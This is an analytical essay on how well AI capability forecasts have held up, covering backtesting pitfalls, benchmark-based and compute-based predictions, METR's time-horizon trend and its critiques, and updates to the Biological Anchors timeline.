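Benchmark data probably has survivorship bias. Researchers keep publishing scores on tests where models are improving and lose interest in tests where scores stay near zero. A backtest on today's well-documented benchmarks may therefore show more progress than a backtest on all the benchmarks proposed in 2022.

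### Testing too many methods

Investors have used backtests for much longer than AI forecasters have, and have often lost money by trusting them. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) shows how few attempts it takes to find a worthless strategy that would have done well in the past. If 20 independent useless methods each have a 5% chance of passing a backtest, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, as with the 20 unrelated pairs in the infant-care example.

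Holding back some of the data does not solve this, because the researcher can try all 20 methods on the held-back data too and report only the one that passed. Readers need to know how many methods the researcher tried, and Bailey and colleagues say financial analysts rarely disclose it.

They also calculated how good the best of several useless strategies will look. Investors often use the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free asset by how much the return varies. If a researcher tests ten strategies with a true ratio of zero on one year of data, the best will have a measured ratio of 1.57 on average. With five years of data, trying more than 45 independent variants almost guarantees a measured ratio of 1 for at least one of them. Similar variants count as fewer independent attempts.

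The 5% figure may be too favorable to AI forecasts. Benchmark scores have mostly risen, so almost any method that predicts a rise can beat a baseline that assumes no change. If a mediocre method has a 50% chance of passing, trying five independent ones gives a 97% chance that at least one passes. A harder baseline, such as assuming the last gain will repeat, makes a pass more informative.

Bailey and colleagues praise two investment researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, for a stronger test. Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that in six months they would publish its results on data that did not yet exist. An AI forecaster can do the same by publishing a method, its forecasts and the scoring rule before the next models come out.

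### Predicting scores from compute and from other scores

David Owen's 2024 study *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen found that overall performance was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not. An average can be easier to forecast partly because unexpectedly good results on some tasks cancel unexpectedly bad results on others. But someone worried about a particular ability, such as hacking, needs a forecast for that task.

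Owen's data included models from many developers, some of whom get much better performance than others from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by predicting a model's score on a difficult task from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Across 77 models, a single weighted average of the benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80% of their variation, and three such averages together accounted for about 97%. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the score on each new task from the three averages.

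They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and tested them on 30 models trained with more. The curves predicted several abilities that other researchers had called "emergent" because they seemed to appear suddenly in large models. Curves based on training compute did much worse. In a separate test on agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row, curves fitted to weaker models closely predicted GPT-4's performance.

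Ruan and colleagues also guarded against overfitting their backtest by publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checking them that September against 20 models released in the meantime. The predictions remained accurate, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than any model used in the fit. This is better evidence than the original test, because nobody could have chosen the formulas to suit those 20 models.

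However, the formulas do not contain dates. To predict how a future model will do on a difficult task, a forecaster first needs its scores on the ordinary benchmarks. The formulas' success therefore supports the claim that different abilities rise together in a regular way, but not any claim about how soon they will rise.

### Three forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues did include dates when they backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and tested it on that group. They scored only the forecasts for the best models of each period.

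Two of the methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then used it to predict the scores. One general measure was a weighted average of benchmark scores, like the one Ruan and colleagues had used. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The typical errors (root-mean-square, which gives large misses extra weight) were, in percentage points:

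| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Average of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The worst and second-best methods both use the Elo rating, which suggests that the ranking is partly luck. Each test included only a few leading models, and some covered as little as two months. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method for their real forecasts because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack the other scores. That makes overfitting less of a concern than if they had chosen the top-ranked method. But they were forecasting almost a year ahead, and they acknowledged that their backtest provided little evidence about longer periods.

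In February 2025 they published forecasts for three tests of AI agents. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench of machine-learning research problems on which 1 is the score of human experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the start and end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | Forecast for January 2026 | End of 2025 |
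|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The forecast was six points too high for SWE-bench Verified, 16 points too low for Cybench and 0.40 too low for RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a maximum of 1.67 on RE-Bench, so the 0.40 error equals about 24 percentage points. The typical error across the three tests was about 17 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. The weakest baseline, which assumes no change, would have had an error of about 33 points, roughly twice as large as the forecast's. The RE-Bench comparison is rough because the final score covers only five of the seven tasks and the forecast assumed little effort to get the best out of each model.

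Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for reasoning models, which do much more computation before they answer. OpenAI introduced these models in September 2024, and nearly all the models in the fit were older. The warning was right for two of the three tests. They deserve some credit for judgement, but not much for the method, because they did not say how much higher the scores might be.

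They also forecast when the best systems would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. Their central estimate was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. That forecast did well, since the best score was 80.9% at the end of 2025 and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists 97% for Claude Opus 5 on September 1, 2026. A second forecast, for models running in a simple program without special tuning, put 90% in January 2028, which was at least 16 months too late. Claude Opus 5 got its 97% with Mini-SWE-agent, a simple program used for the benchmark's own "Bash Only" ranking (Willison, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, 2026).

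On RE-Bench, the central estimate for matching human experts was December 2026, about a year too late. The outcome fell within the 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033, but that interval was nearly eight years wide and would have included most plausible outcomes.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the leading models get nearly everything right, so none of them provides a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks together using 1,324 scores from 179 models. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, test B connects all three. Their formula gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

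score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o (capability 1.77) would score about 33% and GPT-5 (capability 2.65) about 88%.

Ho and colleagues fit these numbers without using release dates or compute. When they plotted the best models' capabilities against time, they found a roughly straight line rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The formula did not require a straight line, so the straightness is a finding about the scores. Extending the line to October 2028 gave a capability of about 4.4, which exceeds GPT-5's by three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

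The scale is least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores fall on the flat part of the S-curve and reveal little about how difficult the test is. A single number also hides specialisation. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than expected on a test involving images.

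Ho and colleagues reported one backtest of their trend. A line fitted to data up to September 2024 underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models. They deliberately chose the worst possible cut-off, just before those models arrived, whereas the usual problem with backtests is that forecasters choose ones that favour their method. The result shows how badly the method can do when companies change how they build models.

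They also looked for a change in the growth rate and found one in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But their procedure flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even if it caught every real acceleration, a flag would be at most about 2.6 times as likely with a real acceleration as without one. The April 2024 change fell just short of the threshold for being flagged. METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024, which supports the finding, although many of the same models are in both data sets.

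The choice between these growth rates makes a large difference to the forecast. Epoch AI now publishes the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One of the original units is therefore worth about 24 index points. Starting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the three rates imply:

| Rate used | Points a year | June 2026 | August 2026 |
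|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8.4 | 157.0 | 158.4 |
| Whole period | 13.1 | 161.0 | 163.1 |
| After April 2024 | 16.4 | 163.7 | 166.4 |
| Best measured model | | 162.5 | 162.5 |

The best model in both months was Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, and Epoch AI gives its score a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The published trend has predicted scores well so far. This is strong evidence against a return to the old pace but only weak evidence against the faster one, and the results so far cover less than a third of the period to October 2028. Scores also change as Epoch adds data. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.06 points in that list but 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and one point is about a month of progress at the current rate.

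### How many independent measurements are there?

Having many data points can make a forecast look better tested than it is. For example, the six benchmarks in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest amount to fewer than six independent tests, because one underlying average explains most of the variation in scores like these. The arrival of reasoning models raised scores on many benchmarks at once.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the data could not support the analysis without strong assumptions. Costa audited the public evidence available by August 12, 2026. Of the 62 AI systems in the audit, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. Companies with closed models, which outsiders cannot download, mostly no longer disclose enough to estimate compute, and all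 of METR's measurements in the sample were of closed models. Any direct estimate of how time horizons relate to compute therefore rests on seven systems, which are not a random sample.

Most of the measurements also came from one source, METR, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). Costa calculated an effective number of sources by dividing 1 by the sum of each source's squared share. The sum was 0.542, so the 16 sources in the data were as concentrated as 1.85 sources of equal size. METR's share would probably be smaller in a broader collection, because Costa had selected systems partly for a study of compute and capability.

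Fifty-two results from one source still contain more information than one result, but how much more depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If the errors of every pair among n measurements have a correlation of r, the average of the measurements is about as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With 52 measurements and a correlation of only 0.1, that is equivalent to between eight and nine independent measurements. Correlated errors may affect a growth rate less than an average, because an error that inflates every system's result by the same factor leaves the rate unchanged. An error that gets larger for better systems would change the rate, and further measurements from the same source would repeat that error.

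New versions of a benchmark can introduce that kind of error. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions of its time-horizon tests. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.0 to 2.6. If the old version showed horizons doubling every seven months, the new one would show the same systems doubling about every six. A forecaster who joined the old results to the new ones could mistake the change in tests for faster progress.

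Seven systems are too few to measure the conversion accurately. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change of scale reliably would take 31 systems measured on both versions, if they were as noisy and as spread out as these seven. Costa recommends that forecasters state which version of each benchmark they used and how they converted between versions, and that they set the rules of a backtest before running it.

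## Did the time-horizon trend predict the systems that came after it?

METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025 and kept measuring new AI systems. By November 2026 it had 20 months of results that did not exist when it fitted the original trend. Those results are temporally novel, but the first paper offered two growth rates and METR later changed the tasks, which complicates the test.

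### How METR gets from tasks to a trend

METR starts by timing how long people take to complete tasks. The March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one of eight hours is to greatly speed up software that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. METR wrote the 66 shortest tasks before seeing any AI system attempt them, which removed one opportunity for fudging.

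AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a one-hour horizon and β = 1, a system would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. This logistic curve describes one system's results on tasks of different lengths, and it has no bearing on whether progress over the years also follows a logistic curve.

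Finally, METR draws its trend line through the logarithms of the leading systems' horizons, and the slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though AI systems usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and success varies widely between tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

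### Seven months or four?

In March 2025 the best system was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend may have sped up in 2024. According to the essay *METR time horizons*, the faster rate was one doubling every three to five months and rested on only six systems.

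Anyone could have used the paper to calculate what each rate implied for later systems. The table does this, starting from a time horizon of 50 minutes on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release date and using a doubling time of four months as the middle of the faster range. METR's estimates come from its current task set, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| System | Released | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
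|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.0 hours | 1.1 hours | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.1 hours | 8.5 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

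Forecasts that assume the time horizon doubles every seven months are below METR's interval for all five systems. Forecasts that assume a four-month doubling time are also too low every time, but they fall inside the interval for three of the systems and at its bottom edge for Mythos Preview. METR later estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 60 minutes instead of 50. Starting from 60 minutes raises every forecast by a fifth, but the seven-month forecasts are still below the interval for all five systems.

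The result was less clear on the original tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes (interval 68 to 281) and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes (interval 110 to 1,268). A seven-month doubling time predicted 85 and 121 minutes, which were within these intervals, so that rate was still defensible at the end of 2025. In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This raised the estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

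The new tasks also changed the trend. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates. The GPT-4 estimates that changed so much are now about three and a half minutes, in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's length is a poor predictor of its difficulty for AI. So a growth rate measured from 2023 starts from one of the least reliable parts of the scale.

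METR changed its tasks again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that METR expects some of the new tasks to take people far longer than any in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the four-month rate did well. It gives about 32 hours by November 2026, while the seven-month rate gives less than seven.

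*METR time horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days in Time Horizon 1.1, but the tasks are different, so the comparison can't show whether growth has begun to slow.

### Which claim earned the credit?

Both rates imply that horizons would keep growing exponentially. Later results support that claim over the view that progress would stall in 2025 or 2026. They also make the remark about a speed-up more credible, and the seven-month rate less credible as a guide to the near future.

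How much credit the paper deserves for that remark is hard to say, because Kwa and colleagues gave no probability for it. Suppose a reader in March 2025 had given the seven-month rate 70% and the four-month rate 30%. Suppose also that a horizon of at least 8.5 hours by April 2026 had a 2% chance at the slower rate and a 50% chance at the faster one. The reader's overall probability for that outcome was then

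0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.164

After seeing the outcome, the reader should put about 91% on the faster rate. The outcome favours the reader by 16 to 1 over someone who expected a stall and gave that outcome a 1% chance, but it favours someone who had committed to the four-month rate over the reader by about 3 to 1. A forecaster who mentions two rates and later cites only the one that worked is therefore claiming the credit due to someone who committed to that rate, despite having taken the smaller risk of hedging between the two.

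Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote in a note METR published in January 2026 that the most important numbers were the long-run slope and the date when horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, and that the paper did well on both. But the March 2025 paper's range for that date, late 2028 to early 2031, now looks too late. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, even a return to the slower seven-month doubling time would bring horizons to 167 hours by about the end of March 2028. At that rate, it would take until late 2028 only if Mythos Preview's horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval.

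### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of 2026. After Claude Opus 4.6, horizons would have had to double only once in ten months to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, which is slower than any rate METR had reported.

Cotra's view changed in March only partly because of the measured horizon. Cotra also pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had ported a very large game. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly, but better than their measured horizons suggested. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

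If the reported time horizon of about a working week is right, it was close to 40 hours, the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high about one time in five. The median was clearly too low, but one result at the 80th percentile is weak evidence that the range was too narrow. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative, which is a harsher verdict than this one result justifies.

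The March review was prompted by Claude Opus 4.6, so it can't be credited with predicting that model. But it also suggested that METR might struggle to create software tasks long enough to measure the best systems through the end of the year. In May, when METR added Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### A curve that levels off

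In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's original data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to 15 leading systems from that data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Growth on the fitted curve stopped speeding up and began to slow on June 6, 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

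Those errors are in squared minutes. Their square roots give a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and about 18 for the exponential. The size of that difference depends on measuring errors in minutes, so it may be less decisive than it seems.

Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute when METR measured two seconds, and gives a recent system 160 minutes when METR measured 176. The errors are 58 seconds and 16 minutes, so if we square them in minutes, the recent system's error counts about 270 times as much as GPT-2's. But the curve is off by a factor of 30 for GPT-2, or nearly five doublings, and by only 10% for the recent system, or about a seventh of a doubling. If we square the errors in doublings instead, GPT-2's error counts more than 1,000 times as much as the recent system's.

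Minimising errors in minutes therefore fits a curve mostly to the last few systems, while minimising errors in logarithms fits it to growth across the whole period. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid in minutes and METR fitted its exponential in logarithms, so scoring both in minutes favours the sigmoid. The sigmoid also has three free parameters, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable.

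METR's time-horizon estimates are better compared on a logarithmic scale than in minutes, because their uncertainty has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which covers more minutes as horizons grow. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. A curve that comes within a few minutes of such estimates may well be fitting their noise.

The sigmoid still implied a definite prediction, because a curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here was June 6, 2025. The closest systems before and after that date were o3, which METR put at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109. The curve must have been near 100 minutes on that date, so its ceiling was about 200 minutes.

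METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the sigmoid paper. The interval around that estimate included the paper's ceiling of 200 minutes, so it did not yet refute the ceiling. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview did. The bottom of METR's interval for Mythos Preview is 510 minutes, two and a half times the ceiling. METR's newer tasks explain only part of this gap. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% between the two task sets, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to only about 310 minutes.

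So the curve with the much smaller error on past data failed within months. This does not rule out every sigmoid, because one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would have looked exponential over the whole period.

Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They did not present their sigmoid as a forecast to rely on, and its failure does not refute their point about fragility. Both curves fit the past reasonably well, but their forecasts for the following year differed several-fold, and only results from new systems could show which was closer.

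Their paper also has a second model, which treats a system's horizon as the product of two abilities, each following its own sigmoid. One is the base ability that a language model gets from its size and training data, and the other is reasoning, which AI companies began to train for explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several sigmoids whose turning points are spread out over time can keep growing steeply until the last one levels off. On this view, exponential growth continues only as long as new breakthroughs replace old ones, which past data can't guarantee.

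With both abilities following sigmoids, the two-part model had an error of 204, between those of the single sigmoid and METR's exponential. Its turning points were November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning, so it allowed for strong growth into mid-2026. The Mythos Preview result therefore counts against the single sigmoid but not against this model. After June 2026 the reasoning part could at most double, and base ability was already levelling off, so the horizon should have had little more than one doubling left. The November update is some evidence against such a slowdown, but it came only five months after the turning point and used different tasks.

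In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) jointly estimated the difficulty of every task and the ability of every system, and compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time. One gave exponential growth in horizons, two allowed growth faster than exponential, and one levelled off. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave different dates for when horizons would reach 125 years, a threshold that matters in a timelines model by the forecasting group AI Futures. The average date was July 2032 for the exponential shape and December 2029 for one of the faster ones, while the shape that levelled off almost never reached the threshold. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The data contained almost no information about that date, so the probabilities Moss had assumed for it hardly changed.

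A commenter with access to METR's data pointed out that Moss's analysis left out the systems from 2019 to 2022, and suggested that some of the shapes would fit those years badly. Moss added those systems and again found little difference between the four shapes. The Bayes factor between these shapes is close to 1, so the trend gives almost no reason to prefer one of them.

### Could the measure have shown anything else?

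A trend passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed it had the trend been false. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) argued that METR's method nearly guarantees exponential growth because, once METR assumes a logistic relation between task length and success, a new system that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the line. As evidence, shash42 rebuilt the trend from each system's overall score and the list of task lengths, without using data on which tasks the system had solved.

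Several people replied with calculations. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the logistic with a different curve and still got an exponential trend. Another commenter assumed no particular curve and estimated success separately around each task length, which gave wider intervals but a similar trend. After these replies, shash42 leaned towards thinking that the choice of curve did not matter.

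The METR employee offered another explanation. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of how long they take humans, and AI systems' overall scores have risen at a steady rate. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over 16 doublings, from one second to about 18 hours, and a system solves every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Each doubling of the horizon then adds 6.25 percentage points to the score. If the score rises by 6.25 points every seven months, the measured horizon doubles every seven months.

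The measure could therefore have shown a slowdown. If the gain had fallen to 6.25 points every 14 months, the doubling time would have risen to 14 months, and if scores had stopped rising, the line would have flattened. Nguyen and Fithian add that the method doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it found exponential growth in the systems without assuming it.

The choice of scale still affects how dramatic that finding looks. One commenter observed that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 66%, 70% and 75% across METR's tasks, a gain of nine points, while their time horizons roughly tripled. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly and found that, after rescaling, it matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Progress on their scale is a fairly straight line and becomes exponential only when converted into human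 time. The evidence that progress has not slowed holds on either scale, but calling that progress exponential is informative only if human working time is a meaningful measure of what AI can do.

There is more reason to worry about which tasks METR used. In the original set, most of the tasks longer than a minute came from one collection, HCAST, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* considers HCAST's flaws more serious than the general problem of unrealistic tasks. Only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading systems improved during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the six between two and four hours, which lowered its time-horizon estimate to 59 minutes. Many of the tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. Their topics are public, and AI companies already want to improve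 at such work. A company could raise its system's measured horizon by training on similar problems without making the system better at much else.

In METR's January note, Kwa accepted part of this criticism. Companies can train AI on almost any task that a computer can grade, Kwa wrote, so it is hard to build such tasks without overestimating how AI will do in the real world. METR also tends to write tasks that current systems fail but systems a year or two later might manage, which could bias the sample.

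Other evidence makes it less likely that the growth comes only from METR's choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, which has its own estimates of how long each problem takes, and found exponential growth with an even shorter doubling time. They also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that a single curve fits results on an unrelated machine-learning benchmark from June 2023 to February 2026. However, it had no data on how long those tasks take humans, so it used language models' guesses.

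### The shortage of long tasks

METR's measurements become less certain as AI systems improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated time horizon. But METR had measured how long people took on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

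The errors matter most for comparisons between individual systems. After METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, Kwa wrote "I really have no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, the intervals are too wide to separate systems with obviously different abilities, so the trend is visible over several years but not over a few months.

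Errors in estimated task lengths matter less for the growth rate, unless they get larger as tasks get longer. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has warned that if METR systematically misjudges the length of long tasks, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler points out that if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would appear shorter than they should. Outsiders cannot test this without more of METR's data. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which is another source of error. Including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

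Only a very large measurement error would make these figures consistent with a seven-month doubling time. The time horizon rose from 50 minutes in February 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026, which is about 5.6 doublings in 21 months, or one every 3.8 months. If METR had overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two, the later figure would be 20 hours and the doubling time about 4.6 months. A seven-month doubling time would require an overestimate by a factor of six. An error that large is possible for a single task with no measured human time, but it would be surprising if it were consistent across the longest tasks.

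The error could also run in the other direction, because a horizon depends on whose completion times METR uses. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

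Longer tasks raise a further problem that better timing cannot solve. Nguyen and Fithian note that difficulty may not keep rising with human time as it has so far, and that a method that assumes a straight-line relation would not detect a change. Kwa is concerned that most projects that take people months involve working with others, while METR's tasks are self-contained. A system with a three-year horizon might be able to take a person's place on a three-year project if it got a manager's usual feedback, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. When Kwa wrote the note, METR had no tasks in which a system exchanged messages with a person as it worked, so its data could not show which of these a three-year horizon would mean.

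## Does a compute-based timeline gain support when its inputs are corrected afterwards?

A compute-based timeline starts from what goes into AI systems, mainly chips, money and better algorithms, whereas METR's time-horizon trend extends a measurement of what the systems can do. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors, gave a median date of about 2050, which few forecasters still believe. Updating the report's inputs with newer measurements moves the date to around 2030, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), treats this as good news for forecasting.

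### How Biological Anchors gets a date

The approach is older than Cotra's report. In the late 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec extended a graph of the computing power of chips and supercomputers, and expected machines to match the human brain around 2010. Ray Kurzweil later made a similar argument for 2029. Alexander thinks Moravec's date failed because it was based on the computation needed to run a mind, which is much less than is needed to train one.

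Cotra's report forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It begins by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew this, so Cotra took several estimates from biology. One is the computation a person's brain performs as they grow up. Another, far higher, is the computation performed by all the brains in evolutionary history. The estimates in between assume an AI system that does about as many calculations per second as a brain, and they differ in how long the system must work on a task before training can tell whether it did well. If that takes a day instead of a second, training needs 86,400 times as much computation. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra spread 90% of the probability over these estimates and kept 10% for the possibility that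 all of them are far too low.

The other half of the model forecasts how much effective compute developers will have. Tom Davidson, who published a successor model through Open Philanthropy in 2023, writes it as a product:

effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Cotra's model has the same ingredients, except that better algorithms lower the requirement instead of raising the supply, with the same effect. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that the requirement is at or below that year's supply. For example, if developers could afford 10³³ effective FLOP in 2040, and there were a 40% probability that the requirement was no higher than that, the model would give a 40% chance by 2040. Cotra's actual results were 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's earlier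 essay *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Davidson mainly added feedback, in which AI systems that can do part of the research should speed up the rest. Davidson also used a different milestone, AI that could do every task people were doing in the 2020 economy, which the model predicted for the early 2040s.

### What later measurements showed

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's report as well. According to Alexander, effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year in both models but actually grew by a factor of 10.7. Both models were close on spending and the price of computation. Their big mistake was the rate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year in the models, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a tripling.

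In Crox's own figures, which are different, Davidson's model predicted growth of about 2.5x a year, against a measured 12x. (Alexander also gives 3.6x as the actual growth in physical compute, so the 3.6x for the two forecasts may be a slip.) Crox's figures also spread the error more widely, because the model was too slow by a factor of more than two on both physical compute and software. Multiplying the growth rates Crox lists for the model's default settings gives about 1.9x a year for physical compute, where Epoch AI found 4x to 5x, and about 1.2x for software, where it found 3x.

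Alexander's verdict applies better to Cotra's forecast. Cotra projected that a training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, at a time when the most expensive runs cost a small fraction of that. Epoch AI later put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, at about $400 million. Spending was growing 2.5-fold a year, so the forecast was about one year early, which is very good for a five-year forecast of a quantity that grew so much.

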